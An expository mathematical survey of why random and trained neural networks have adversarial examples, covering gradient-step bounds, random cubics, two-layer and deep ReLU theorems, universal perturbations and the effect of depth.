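Networks still do worse than people under small perturbations, even after training against attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four classifiers trained this way for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The most accurate one labels 79.7% of unaltered images correctly, but 62.3% when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

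The reply therefore gives a good reason to look for the cause in the network, but it doesn't show that random weights are the right model of trained ones. Lazy training is an intermediate case, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that networks trained this way remain vulnerable whatever the training algorithm.

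## Why one gradient step is enough in a random two-layer network

In a random two-layer network, the gradient at a fixed input points almost straight at a nearby point where the score has the opposite sign. This is because the score and the length of the gradient are both of order one, and the gradient hardly changes over a distance of order one.

### The gradient-step inequality

Suppose f(x) is positive. (If it is negative, apply the argument to −f.) Let g = ‖∇f(x)‖, and let u = ∇f(x)/g be the unit vector along the gradient. Let Δ(r) be the largest value of ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r. It measures how far f is from being linear within distance r of x.

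Now move from x in the direction −u. After a distance t, the score is changing at the rate −u·∇f(x − tu). At the start this rate is −g, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most −g + Δ(r) as long as t ≤ r. Integrating from 0 to r gives

f(x − ru) ≤ f(x) − r(g − Δ(r)).

So a gradient step of length r flips the sign if r(g − Δ(r)) > f(x). If Δ were zero, any step longer than the first-order distance f(x)/g would be enough.

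By the same calculation, a change of length r in any direction lowers the score by at most r(g + Δ(r)). If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length over the relevant distance, a gradient step 1.12 times as long as the first-order distance flips the sign, and no change shorter than 0.9 times that distance can. One gradient step is therefore nearly the best possible attack when the function is this close to linear.

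Bubeck and colleagues use an equivalent statement. If a gradient step would change the score by η if the function were linear, the actual change differs from η by at most |η|Δ/g. They state this for continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which is slightly too general, since the Cantor staircase rises from 0 to 1 even though its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The statement does hold for smooth networks and random ReLU networks.

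A moderate score and a large enough gradient do not guarantee that one gradient step will flip the sign, unless the function is also close to linear along the step. Take f(x) = 2 + sin x₁ at x = 0. The score is 2 and the gradient has length 1, so the first-order distance is 2. But f never falls below 1, because the gradient shrinks to zero before the step covers that distance.

For a smooth function, we can bound Δ using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If its spectral norm is at most M everywhere within distance r of x, then Δ(r) ≤ Mr. When the score and gradient are of order one, one gradient step is enough to flip the sign if M tends to zero as d grows.

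### A Gaussian random function

All three quantities are easy to calculate for a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance

E[f(x)f(y)] = K(x·y/d).

Here K is a power series with non-negative coefficients. By a theorem of Schoenberg, only such series give a valid covariance on the sphere in every dimension (recalled in Belius, Černý and colleagues, 2021, *Triviality of the geometry of mixed p-spin spherical Hamiltonians with external field*). Physicists call random functions with such a covariance spherical spin glasses. The choice K(q) = q gives the random linear classifier.

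For an input of length √d, x·x/d = 1, so the variance of f(x) is K(1). Differentiating the covariance once in xᵢ and once in yⱼ, and then setting y = x, gives the covariance of two partial derivatives:

E[∂ᵢf(x)∂ⱼf(x)] = K′(1)/d·[i = j] + K″(1)xᵢxⱼ/d²,

where [i = j] is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Adding up the d terms with i = j gives

E‖∇f(x)‖² = K′(1) + K″(1)/d.

The second term vanishes as d grows. The squared length also stays close to its mean, because it is essentially a sum of d − 1 independent squares, one for each direction perpendicular to x. So the first-order distance is close to √(K(1)/K′(1)) times the absolute value of a standard normal variable, whatever the dimension.

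Two more derivatives give the size of the Hessian. In directions perpendicular to x, its entries are normal with variance K″(1)/d² off the diagonal and twice that on it. Belius and colleagues list these variances in a different normalisation. A symmetric d × d matrix of this kind has a spectral norm of about 2√d times the standard deviation of an off-diagonal entry, which here is

2√(K″(1)/d).

According to *Conditioning the complexity of random landscapes on marginal optima* (2024), the spectrum has the same width at every point of the sphere.

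### A random cubic

For K(q) = q³, the function is a random cubic polynomial,

f(x) = d^(−3/2)·Σ gᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ,

with an independent standard normal coefficient gᵢⱼₖ for every triple of coordinates. At d = 784 it has about 480 million coefficients.

Since K(1) = 1, K′(1) = 3 and K″(1) = 6, the score has standard deviation 1, the gradient has length about √3 = 1.73, and the Hessian has norm about 2√(6/d) = 4.9/√d. The median first-order distance is 0.67/1.73 = 0.39.

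| | d = 784 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Median first-order distance, relative to ‖x‖ | 1.4% | 0.10% |
| Norm of the Hessian | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| Largest change in the gradient over that distance, relative to its length | 3.9% | 0.28% |

The last row uses the Hessian at x. For a cubic, the Hessian changes by only about r/d, up to a constant, over a distance r, so the figures hardly depend on where we evaluate it. In *Geometry and temperature chaos in mixed spherical spin glasses at low temperature*, Ben Arous, Subag and Zeitouni (2018) proved the much stronger result that a bound of order 1/√d holds at every point of the ball of radius √d at once, except with a probability that falls exponentially with d. Their result covers every polynomial K, and power series whose coefficients shrink fast enough.

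Even these small changes overstate the error of a gradient step, because they allow for a step in the most curved direction. The part of the gradient perpendicular to x is independent of the Hessian restricted to directions perpendicular to x, so the second derivative along the gradient is essentially a normal random variable with standard deviation √12/d. For d = 784, this is 0.004, about a fortieth of the Hessian's norm.

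Over the whole sphere, the same cubic is extremely complicated. Its expected number of critical points, where the slope along the sphere is zero, grows like 2^(d/2), which is about 10^118 for d = 784. This follows from a formula of Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý, restated by Chen, Lu and Sen (2026) in *Universality of Annealed Complexity in the Spherical Pure p-Spin Model*. The paper shows that the growth rate stays the same if the coefficients are a mixture of normal numbers and, for example, coin tosses of ±1.

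But a typical input is far from all of these critical points. The slope at a typical input is about 1.73, and moving a distance r changes it by at most order r/√d. Reaching a point where the slope is zero therefore requires moving a distance of order √d, which is comparable to the length of the input.

The number of critical points also has little to do with how easily the sign flips. Belius and colleagues add a fixed linear function to f. For the cubic, once the gradient of the linear function is longer than √3, the sum has only one maximum and one minimum on the sphere, with probability tending to one. But adding the linear function lengthens the gradient and leaves the Hessian unchanged, so a short gradient step still flips the sign at a typical input.

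### The score and gradient of a two-layer network

The random cubic is closely related to a neural network. On the sphere of radius √d, it is the infinite-width limit of the random two-layer network defined earlier,

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x))/√k

with the activation ψ(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6. Bubeck and colleagues study this network at finite width, with ordinary activations.

The score again has variance E[ψ(X)²] for a standard normal X. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds sums of independent terms whose moments do not grow too fast, shows that large scores are about as rare as they would be for a normal variable.

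The gradient is

∇f(x) = (a₁ψ′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + a_kψ′(w_k·x)w_k)/√k.

The average squared length of the gradient is about E[ψ′(X)²], because each wᵢ has length close to 1 and the random signs aᵢ make the products of terms from different neurons average to zero. The proof must also rule out an unusually short gradient, which is harder because the factor ψ′(wᵢ·x) depends on the weights it multiplies. Bubeck and colleagues therefore fix the k numbers wᵢ·x and consider only the part of the gradient perpendicular to x. The perpendicular parts of the weight vectors are still independent normal vectors after this conditioning, so this part of the gradient is also a normal vector, and its squared length stays close to the average of ψ′(wᵢ·x)² over the neurons.

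For ReLU, E[ψ(X)²] and E[ψ′(X)²] are both ½, so the standard deviation of the score and the length of the gradient are both 0.71. For tanh, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the gradient length is 0.68. The median first-order distance is 0.67 for ReLU and 0.62 for tanh.

### From one direction to all directions

For a smooth activation, the Hessian is

∇²f(x) = (a₁ψ″(w₁·x)w₁w₁ᵀ + … + a_kψ″(w_k·x)w_kw_kᵀ)/√k.

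Take a unit vector v chosen before we draw the network. The second derivative in that direction is

vᵀ∇²f(x)v = (a₁ψ″(w₁·x)(w₁·v)² + … + a_kψ″(w_k·x)(w_k·v)²)/√k.

Each wᵢ·v has size about 1/√d, so each (wᵢ·v)² is about 1/d. The k terms have random signs, so their sum is of order √k/d. Dividing by √k gives a second derivative of order 1/d. If v is perpendicular to x, the variance of this second derivative is 3E[ψ″(X)²]/d².

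The spectral norm, however, is the largest absolute second derivative along any unit vector v, including one chosen after seeing the network. To bound it, we replace the sphere of directions with a finite net, a set of points such that every unit vector lies within ε of one of them. The volume argument in Vershynin's *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) shows that (1 + 2/ε)^d points are enough.

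Let A be the matrix, let v be the unit vector at which |vᵀAv| is largest, and let v′ be the nearest net point. Then vᵀAv and v′ᵀAv′ differ by at most 2ε‖A‖_sp. For ε = ¼, the norm is therefore at most twice the largest value on the net, and the net needs at most 9^d points. Adding up the probabilities of failure at all these points gives, in the form that *Finite-time Identification of Stable Linear Systems* (2020) uses,

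P(‖A‖_sp > ρ) ≤ 9^d·max P(|v′ᵀAv′| > ρ/2),

where the maximum is over the net points v′.

Suppose that vᵀAv is normal with standard deviation σ/d in every fixed direction. The chance that it exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2e^(−t²d²/(2σ²)). To overcome the factor 9^d, the exponent t²d²/(2σ²) must exceed d·log 9, so t must exceed 2.1σ/√d. The bound on the norm is then 4.2σ/√d. Covering all directions raises the bound from order 1/d to order 1/√d, because the number of directions to check is exponential in d and, for a normal variable, the required t grows as the square root of the logarithm of that number.

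For the random cubic, where σ = √12, the net argument bounds the norm by 14.5/√d. The actual norm is 4.9/√d, so the bound has the right order in d but is about three times too large.

For the network itself, Bubeck and colleagues skip the Hessian and bound the change in the gradient directly. They consider v·(∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)) for a unit vector v and a change δ of length at most R. For a fixed pair (v, δ), this is of order RL/d, where L is the largest slope of ψ′. A net over all such pairs then shows that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

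Δ(R) ≤ 20RL(√(log(Rk/γ)/d) + log(1/γ)/√k).

The width k appears inside the first logarithm because the net has a spacing of 1/k. The proof needs a net this fine because its bound on how fast the expression varies between net points grows like √k. The proof therefore requires log k to be small compared with d, a restriction that Montanari and Wu later removed.

### Three scales around an input

Bubeck and colleagues describe how a network behaves around an input of length √d at different scales. At the macroscopic scale, perturbations are of order √d, comparable to the input itself, and the score function may be very complicated. At the mesoscopic scale, perturbations are much shorter than √d. The gradient of a smooth network barely changes over such distances, so the function is essentially linear. A sign flip needs only a perturbation of length 1, which is well inside this range.

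The gradient of a ReLU network can jump even under perturbations much shorter than 1, because the derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when a neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. No bound on second derivatives can therefore hold. With 1,000 neurons, the nearest such jump is typically only about 0.001 from the input.

Each jump is small, however, because a neuron that switches on or off changes the gradient by a vector of length about 1/√k. If δ is perpendicular to x and has length r ≪ √d, the angle between x and x + δ is about r/√d. A random neuron switches with probability equal to that angle divided by π. For r = 1, this means 1.1% of the neurons switch at d = 784 and 0.08% at d = 150,528.

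The contributions of the switching neurons have random signs and nearly perpendicular directions, so their squared lengths add. For a δ chosen before we draw the network, the gradient changes by about √(r/(π√d)). For r = 1, that is 15% of the gradient's length at d = 784 and 4% at d = 150,528. The change shrinks like d^(−1/4), which is slower than for a smooth activation but still tends to zero.

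The jumps make it harder to go from a finite net to all perturbations, because the gradient can change abruptly between two net points, however close they are. Bubeck and colleagues therefore count the neurons that can switch. For wide networks, they make the net so fine that, with high probability, at most 4d neurons can switch near any net point. Any 4d neurons together contribute at most about √(d/k) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors, which is small if k is much larger than d.

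Narrower networks need a different way of counting the neurons that switch. At most about 2k/log³d neurons have a weighted sum within 1/log³d of zero at x. The others can switch only if the perturbation moves their weighted sums by more than 1/log³d. The spectral norm of the weight matrix limits the sum of the squares of these movements, so a short perturbation can switch only a limited number of these other neurons.

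### The two theorems

Both theorems concern an arbitrary fixed input x of length √d and a single step η∇f(x), where η has the opposite sign to f(x) and size C√log(1/γ)/‖∇f(x)‖². The step flips the sign of f with probability at least 1 − γ, and its length is at most a constant times √log(1/γ). The relative perturbation is therefore of order 1/√d. The constants C, C₁, C₂ and C₃ can differ between the theorems.

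For smooth activations, ψ must be non-constant, and both ψ and ψ′ must have bounded slope. The conditions on width and dimension are

k ≥ C₁log³(1/γ) and d ≥ C₂log(k/γ)·log(1/γ).

The width k can therefore be any size up to exp(o(d)). It has almost no lower limit, and for a fixed γ it need not grow with d.

For ReLU, the conditions are

k ≥ C₁log⁶(d)·log(1/γ), d ≥ C₂log³(d)·log(1/γ) and d/log d ≥ C₃log⁴(k)·log(1/γ).

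Daniely and Schacham proved in 2020 that repeated gradient steps find adversarial examples for ReLU networks with far fewer neurons than input dimensions, and they conjectured that this restriction was unnecessary. For networks with one hidden layer, the ReLU theorem relaxes the restriction to allow widths up to about e^(d^0.24), and it shows that one gradient step is enough.

The argument also works with normally distributed output weights aᵢ and with biases. A bias amounts to an extra input coordinate with a constant value, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

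The constants in the proofs are far too large to give useful bounds for images. For tanh and a success probability of 99%, the proof of the smooth theorem uses a step of length about 217, more than half the length of a 224 × 224 colour image. Under the linear approximation, a step of length 2.4 should be enough. For narrow ReLU networks, the proof bounds the change in the gradient by 60/log d, which is smaller than the gradient's length of 0.71 only when d exceeds 10^36. The theorems establish how the distance scales with d, but experiments are needed to find the dimension at which this scaling begins.

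### The experiment

Bubeck and colleagues sampled random ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width, and random inputs of length √d. For each network f and input x, they looked for the smallest |η| below 20 for which adding η∇f(x) to x changed the sign of the output. The input dimension d ranged from 10 to 500, and the width went up to a million for networks with one hidden layer. For each setting, they tested 100 networks on 100 inputs each, giving 10,000 pairs.

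With one hidden layer, the step flipped every sign once the dimension d and the width k both exceeded 50. In deeper networks, every sign also flipped, but only at larger d and k, and these thresholds rose with the number of layers. The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer.

The success rate alone does not show that the perturbations were small, because η could be as large as 20. With a gradient of length 0.71, that allows a step of length 14, which is twice the length of the input at d = 50 and 63% of it at d = 500. Stronger evidence comes from the smallest η that caused a flip. Over the cases where a flip occurred, its average stayed roughly constant as d and k varied, as did the length of the gradient. The step therefore stayed about the same length while the input's length grew like √d. For one hidden layer, the linear approximation predicts an average η of about 1.1, or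 a step of length 0.8.

A photograph rescaled to length √d would give the same success rate in a random network as the random inputs do, because the first layer is rotationally symmetric. Using random inputs therefore does not make the test easier.

### One direction for every input

The gradient step depends on the input, but Bubeck and colleagues remark that for ReLU they could have used the direction a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k instead, which depends only on the weights. The reason is that ReLU is half linear, since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. Writing v = (a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k)/√k, we get

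f(x) = ½v·x + (a₁|w₁·x| + … + a_k|w_k·x|)/(2√k).

The entries of v are independent normal random variables with variance 1/d. So a random ReLU network is the sum of v·x/2, which is half the output of a random linear classifier, and a term that takes the same value at x and −x.

A step against v lowers the linear part at a rate of about ½, because v has length close to 1. The other part hardly changes, because its gradient sums the same vectors aᵢwᵢ with the extra signs of wᵢ·x, which make it nearly perpendicular to v. The full gradient has length 0.71 and makes an angle of about 45 degrees with v, so a step against v must be √2 times as long as a gradient step to have the same effect. The median length needed to flip the sign with a step against v is 0.95, and a length of 3.6 is enough for 99% of network–input pairs. At d = 150,528, a step of length 3.6 is a relative perturbation of 0.9%.

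The sign of the step still depends on the input's class. Subtracting a multiple of v lowers nearly every score, so it flips positive inputs and leaves negative ones negative. With two classes, a single fixed vector therefore pushes the inputs into one class, and flipping the negative inputs requires the opposite vector.

For other activations, the slope along v is about E[ψ′(X)], so the direction also works whenever this average is nonzero. For the Gaussian random function, the gradients at two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about K′(0)/K′(1), which measures how much of the function is linear.

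| Score function | Standard deviation of the score | Length of the gradient | Median first-order distance | Cosine between gradients at perpendicular inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Wide tanh network | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Wide ReLU network | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Random cubic | 1 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0 |

The random cubic has the shortest first-order distance in the table, but its inputs share no common gradient direction. If the gradients at m inputs are mutually perpendicular, a unit vector can have a cosine of at least c with every gradient only if m ≤ 1/c². A classifier can therefore be vulnerable to gradient steps computed for each input without being vulnerable to a single vector added to all inputs.

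Trained networks are vulnerable to both. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such a vector by going through a set of photographs. Whenever the current vector failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest further change that did. They capped the vector's Euclidean length at 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for a typical image. A single vector still changed the labels of 82% to 90% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Universal perturbations remain a practical concern, and *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) lists face recognition and malware detection among the systems at risk.

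The universal perturbations partly resemble v in the random ReLU network. They moved most images into a few dominant labels, much as a step along v moves inputs into one class. With a thousand classes, a single vector can change most labels this way because few images start with the dominant labels. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computed universal perturbations without any training images, and v can also be computed without them because it depends only on the weights.

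The sizes agree less well. A relative perturbation of 4% is fifteen to twenty times the average the *DeepFool* attack needed when it perturbed each large photograph separately. In the random ReLU network, flipping 90% of the positive inputs with one vector takes only about three times the average gradient step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not look for the shortest universal vector, so the true ratio may be smaller. They also found five universal perturbations for one network, with pairwise cosines of at most 0.1, so that network had no single preferred direction as obvious as v.

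The random model also doesn't explain why universal perturbations carry over between networks. Vectors made for one of the six networks changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. Two independently drawn random networks have nearly perpendicular vectors v, so a step along one network's v would hardly affect the other network. The shared directions must come from what the networks learned. This fits a finding by Jetley and colleagues, described in the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), that the directions in image space that make a network accurate are also the ones that make it vulnerable.

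## Wider, deeper and convolutional random networks

The two-layer theorem covers only one hidden layer, and its proof fails if that layer is too wide. Practical image classifiers have many layers, and for years most of them were convolutional. Between 2020 and 2026, four papers proved that random networks closer to these designs have adversarial examples that an attacker can find by following the gradient. In each proof, controlling the gradient between x and the decision boundary is harder than controlling the score and gradient at x.

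### Layers that shrink

In 2020, Daniely and Schacham proved the first result of this kind, for ReLU networks of constant depth in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input x and most draws of the weights, gradient flow flips the sign within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to a factor of about √log d. Gradient flow moves the input continuously against the gradient at its current position, or along it if the score is negative. Gradient descent with very small steps follows nearly the same path.

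Their proof allows the gradient to change direction as long as its norm does not become too small. The score falls along the flow by ‖∇f‖ per unit of path length. If the gradient has norm at least b everywhere within a distance |f(x)|/b of x, the flow must reach the decision boundary before it leaves that region.

To see what could make the gradient short, write it as a product. For a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_t,

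∇f(x) = W_t D_{t−1}(x) W_{t−1} ⋯ D₁(x) W₁,

where D_j(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer j that is active at x and a 0 for each inactive one. W_t is a single row, and each further multiplication could shrink it. Daniely and Schacham call a matrix c-surjective if it maps the unit ball onto a set that contains the ball of radius c. Multiplying any row vector by such a matrix leaves at least a fraction c of its length, so after t matrices the gradient still has length at least cᵗ.

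A matrix with more rows than columns cannot be surjective, so the layers must shrink. ReLU makes the condition stricter, because each inactive neuron removes a column from the next matrix. About half the neurons are inactive at x, and more may switch off as the input moves away from x. Daniely and Schacham therefore prove a stronger property, that every sufficiently large set of columns forms a surjective matrix.

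There are exponentially many such choices, but one estimate covers them all. Fix a direction u and look at the row uᵀW, whose entries are independent normal numbers. The worst choice of columns keeps the entries that are smallest in absolute value. The smallest fifth of the entries still has about 6.5% of the row's length, and the probability that it has much less is exponentially small in the number of columns. Using a net to cover all directions u multiplies that probability by a factor exponential in the number of rows, so it stays small if there are far fewer rows than columns.

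Few neurons switch off near x. Within a distance of order √log d from x, the vector of weighted sums in each layer moves by a Euclidean length of order √log d. A neuron whose sum is well above zero at x switches off only if that sum changes by order one, so only about log d such neurons in each layer can switch off.

For example, take a network with input dimension d = 150,528 and hidden layers of 15,000 and 1,500 neurons. At x, the three weight matrices preserve at least about 68%, 39% and 71% of the length, so the gradient's length is at least 0.19, compared with a typical 0.5. If the hidden layers had equal widths, the active half of the columns would be too few for the matrix to be surjective, and the argument would give no lower bound.

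The surjectivity theorem holds for any weights, random or trained, that have this property and bounded spectral norms, at inputs where the score is moderate and enough neurons are clearly active. But checking every large choice of columns one by one is infeasible for a matrix of realistic size.

Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They rescaled each image to length 28, which is √784. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of "a few units", or roughly a tenth of the image's length. The median first-order distance for a random ReLU network on this scale is 0.67, so the trained networks were several times more robust. The experiment used only one value of d, so it can't show how the distance scales with d, and the theorem doesn't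 cover networks with hidden layers of equal width.

They conjectured that the theorem also holds for convolutional networks.

### Changing one layer at a time

Bartlett and colleagues confirmed, for nearly all widths, Daniely and Schacham's other conjecture, that the layers do not need to shrink. For a ReLU network with a fixed number ℓ of hidden layers, they need only that the narrowest layer, counting the input, is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. If every width is at most a fixed power of every other, this always holds once d is large enough. With probability at least 1 − p, one gradient step then flips the sign, and its relative size is at most

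C^ℓ·√(log(1/p)/d)

for a constant C. The new score is also at least as far from zero as the old one.

Here the gradient must stay nearly the same, as in the two-layer proof. With several layers, a change in the first layer's active neurons also alters which neurons are active later, and all these changes multiply together. Bartlett and colleagues separate them by replacing the active neurons at y with those at x one layer at a time. With two hidden layers,

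∇f(x) − ∇f(y) = W₃D₂(x)W₂[D₁(x) − D₁(y)]W₁ + W₃[D₂(x) − D₂(y)]W₂D₁(y)W₁.

Multiplying out the right-hand side cancels the two middle products. With ℓ hidden layers, the right-hand side has ℓ terms of this form. The bracket in the j-th term picks out the neurons of layer j that switch between x and y. The factors to its left measure how the output responds to layer j, and the factors to its right measure how layer j responds to the input.

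The response of the output to layer j is a vector that points in a uniformly random direction, so its length is spread over all the neurons. If few neurons switch, the bracket keeps only a small part of it. In the limit of very wide layers, we can calculate how small. A random ReLU layer hardly changes a small angle θ between two inputs, so about a fraction θ/π of the neurons switches in every layer. The ℓ terms are nearly perpendicular to one another, and together they change the gradient by about √(2ℓθ/π) of its length. A perturbation of length 1 gives θ ≈ 1/√d:

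| Hidden layers | Change in the gradient, d = 784 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 26% | 7% |
| 10 | 48% | 13% |

So depth makes the network less linear around x, but the effect grows only as √ℓ. This fits the experiments of Bubeck and colleagues, in which deeper networks needed a larger d before every gradient step worked.

These figures assume a perturbation chosen before we draw the weights. The gradient step depends on the weights, so Bartlett and colleagues use nets of points to bound the change for all short perturbations at once. A narrow layer makes this harder. Suppose the input has 150,528 coordinates and the first hidden layer has 1,000 neurons. A net over the inputs needs a number of points exponential in 150,528, but some of the bounds for later layers fail with a probability exponentially small only in 1,000. The sum of these probabilities over the whole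 net would exceed 1, so it would not give a useful bound.

After the narrow layer, however, everything the network computes depends on just 1,000 numbers. The size of a net over those numbers is exponential in only about 1,000, up to a logarithmic factor. Bartlett and colleagues call this layer a bottleneck and start a new net at every layer narrower than all the layers before it.

The constants in this proof are enormous. With one hidden layer, the proof requires the narrowest width to exceed (C log d_max)^240, where d_max is the largest width. Even with C = 1 and all widths equal, this means more than 10^780 neurons per layer. The factor C^ℓ in the distance is also mostly an artefact of the proof, which bounds the score by a multiple of 2^ℓ and the gradient's length from below by 2^(−ℓ−1), although the two actually shrink together. By the cosine identity, the first-order distance of a random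 ReLU network has essentially the same distribution at every fixed depth.

### Redrawing the rest of the weights

Both the two-layer theorem and its extension to more layers require the largest width to be subexponential in d. Montanari and Wu found this restriction puzzling because it might suggest that exponentially wide networks are more robust, although such networks generalise much as narrower ones do. They removed the restriction without bounding the gradient in every direction around x.

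Take the random two-layer network again, now with standard normal output weights aᵢ, and write gᵢ = wᵢ·x. Its gradient is

∇f(x) = (a₁ψ′(g₁)w₁ + … + a_kψ′(g_k)w_k)/√k.

The factor ψ′(gᵢ) depends on wᵢ only through the single number gᵢ. So, as in the two-layer proof, split each weight vector into a part along x and a part vᵢ perpendicular to x:

wᵢ = (gᵢ/d)x + vᵢ.

The two parts of a normal vector with independent, equally spread entries are independent of each other. Once we fix all the numbers gᵢ and aᵢ, the perpendicular parts keep their original distribution, and we can redraw them without changing anything we have fixed. Putting the split into the gradient gives

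∇f(x) = αx + βz,

where z is a standard normal vector in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to x, independent of all the gᵢ and aᵢ, and

α = (a₁g₁ψ′(g₁) + … + a_kg_kψ′(g_k))/(d√k),

β² = (a₁²ψ′(g₁)² + … + a_k²ψ′(g_k)²)/(dk).

The sum in α has k independent terms with mean zero, so α is of order 1/d and αx has length of order 1/√d. By the law of large numbers, β² is close to E[ψ′(X)²]/d for a standard normal X, so βz has length close to √E[ψ′(X)²]. For ReLU, gψ′(g) = ψ(g), so α is exactly f(x)/d. At d = 784, the part along x then typically has length 0.025, and the perpendicular part has length 0.71.

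Now suppose f(x) is positive and take the step x′ = x − s∇f(x). The weighted sum of neuron i changes by −s wᵢ·∇f(x), which involves wᵢ twice, since the gradient contains wᵢ as well. Montanari and Wu apply the same conditioning again, this time to the weights' components along the gradient. Apart from a term of order s/d, the new weighted sum is

gᵢ′ ≈ gᵢ − (s/√k)aᵢψ′(gᵢ) − (s‖∇f(x)‖/√d)uᵢ,

where the uᵢ are fresh independent standard normal numbers.

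The term with uᵢ pushes each neuron up or down at random, so its effects on the score nearly cancel, but the middle term always pushes the neuron in the direction that lowers the score. Neuron i contributes aᵢψ(gᵢ)/√k to the score, and the middle term changes this by about −(s/k)aᵢ²ψ′(gᵢ)². The k changes add up to −sE[ψ′(X)²], whatever the width.

With s = 1, d = 150,528 and a trillion ReLU neurons, the random term changes each neuron's weighted sum by about 0.0018, and the middle term changes it by about a millionth. But summed over all the neurons, the middle terms lower the score by 0.5, while the random terms change it by about 0.001.

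The score at x′ therefore depends on the step only through three coefficients, those of the two terms above and of the small term left out. To make the approximation rigorous, Montanari and Wu need a central limit theorem that holds uniformly over a small cube in three dimensions. Earlier proofs required bounds that held uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, and they used a net whose spacing depended on the width. In three dimensions, the number of cases doesn't grow with d or k, and the limit on the width disappears.

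The result is f(x′) ≈ f(x) − sE[ψ′(X)²]. For ReLU, s = 3.6 flips the sign with a probability of about 99%, using a step of length 2.6. No fixed s makes this probability tend to one, because the score is approximately normal and so is occasionally too large for the step to flip. The theorem therefore lets s grow with d, as slowly as we like.

The activation can be any non-constant, locally Lipschitz function whose derivative is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU, tanh and t³ qualify, but a step function does not, since its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

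Montanari and Wu's result is less precise about the failure probability because it is more general. For activations with bounded slope, they give an explicit bound, but it contains a term of order d^(−1/4) + k^(−1/4), and d^(−1/4) is still about 5% at d = 150,528. The two-layer theorem of Bubeck and colleagues allows failure probabilities that shrink almost exponentially with d.

For deeper networks, the argument handles one layer at a time. Each weight matrix affects the score and gradient at x only through its products with two vectors: the values coming in from the previous layer and the sensitivities coming back from the output. The rest of the matrix can be redrawn. The resulting theorem holds for any fixed depth, as long as all widths tend to infinity, at any rates.

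### Straight in one direction

Redrawing works because a gradient step uses only one direction. The gradient can turn towards any of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the step without affecting the score along the step.

For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, we can calculate this exactly. The score is then a Gaussian process, so if we know the score and gradient at x, the score at any other point is normal with a mean and variance that follow from the covariance. Move a distance r against the perpendicular part of the gradient, whose length is g, and let φ be the angle between x and the new point, which is about r/√d. The new score has mean

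f(x)·(1 + (tan φ − φ)/π) − r·g·(1 − φ/π)

and a standard deviation of about 0.46·φ^(3/2).

A perfectly linear function would give f(x) − rg. The main correction, φ/π, equals the fraction of neurons that switch between the two points. For r = 1 and d = 784, it reduces the predicted fall in the score by 1.1%, and the random error is 0.003. Over the same distance, the gradient vector changes by about 15% of its length, but nearly all of that change is perpendicular to the step. At d = 150,528, the correction falls to 0.08%.

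The earlier proofs bounded the whole change in the gradient and therefore required much more linearity than an attacker needs. Making the gradient turn as the input moves is a weak defense if the slope along the original direction remains.

### When depth removes the decision boundary

All these theorems hold the depth fixed while d grows, and some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if a random ReLU network has at least d³ hidden layers of a suitable equal width, then with probability at least 0.9, any two points x and y on the unit sphere satisfy

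|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·√(log d/d)·|f(x)|.

For large d, the right-hand side is much smaller than |f(x)|, so the score has the same sign everywhere on the sphere. Multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change the sign either. The network therefore puts every non-zero input in the same class, so there are no adversarial examples.

This happens because a ReLU layer makes any two inputs more alike. If the angle θ between them is small, the next layer reduces it by about θ²/(3π). After ℓ layers, the angle is at most about 3π/ℓ even for inputs that started far apart, which is half a degree after 1,000 layers. The last layer's random weights then give both inputs almost the same score. That score is a random number of order one, so it is unlikely to be close to zero.

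For d = 784, the theorem requires nearly 500 million layers, each with more than 10^231 neurons. Bartlett and colleagues leave open what happens at depths between constant and this extreme.

In the infinite-width limit, we can estimate where gradient steps begin to fail. Each layer multiplies the fall in the score by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between x and the new point at that layer. Multiplying over all the layers gives a factor of about

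(1 + ℓr/(3π√d))^(−3)

for a step of length r. A longer step no longer helps once r passes about 4.7√d/ℓ, and the most that one gradient step can take off the score is about 1.4√d/ℓ standard deviations. The median score is 0.67 standard deviations from zero. One step can therefore flip half of all cases only up to a depth of about 2√d, which is 58 hidden layers for d = 784 and about 800 for d = 150,528. A network can thus have a steep gradient at x and still be almost constant overall, because the slope dies out before the score has fallen far.

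Montanari and Wu object that the very deep network is a special case, since it isn't balanced. If each sign took up a substantial share of the sphere, concentration of measure would guarantee adversarial examples at any depth. They suspect that a single gradient step would be less likely to find them in deeper networks, because deeper random functions are rougher.

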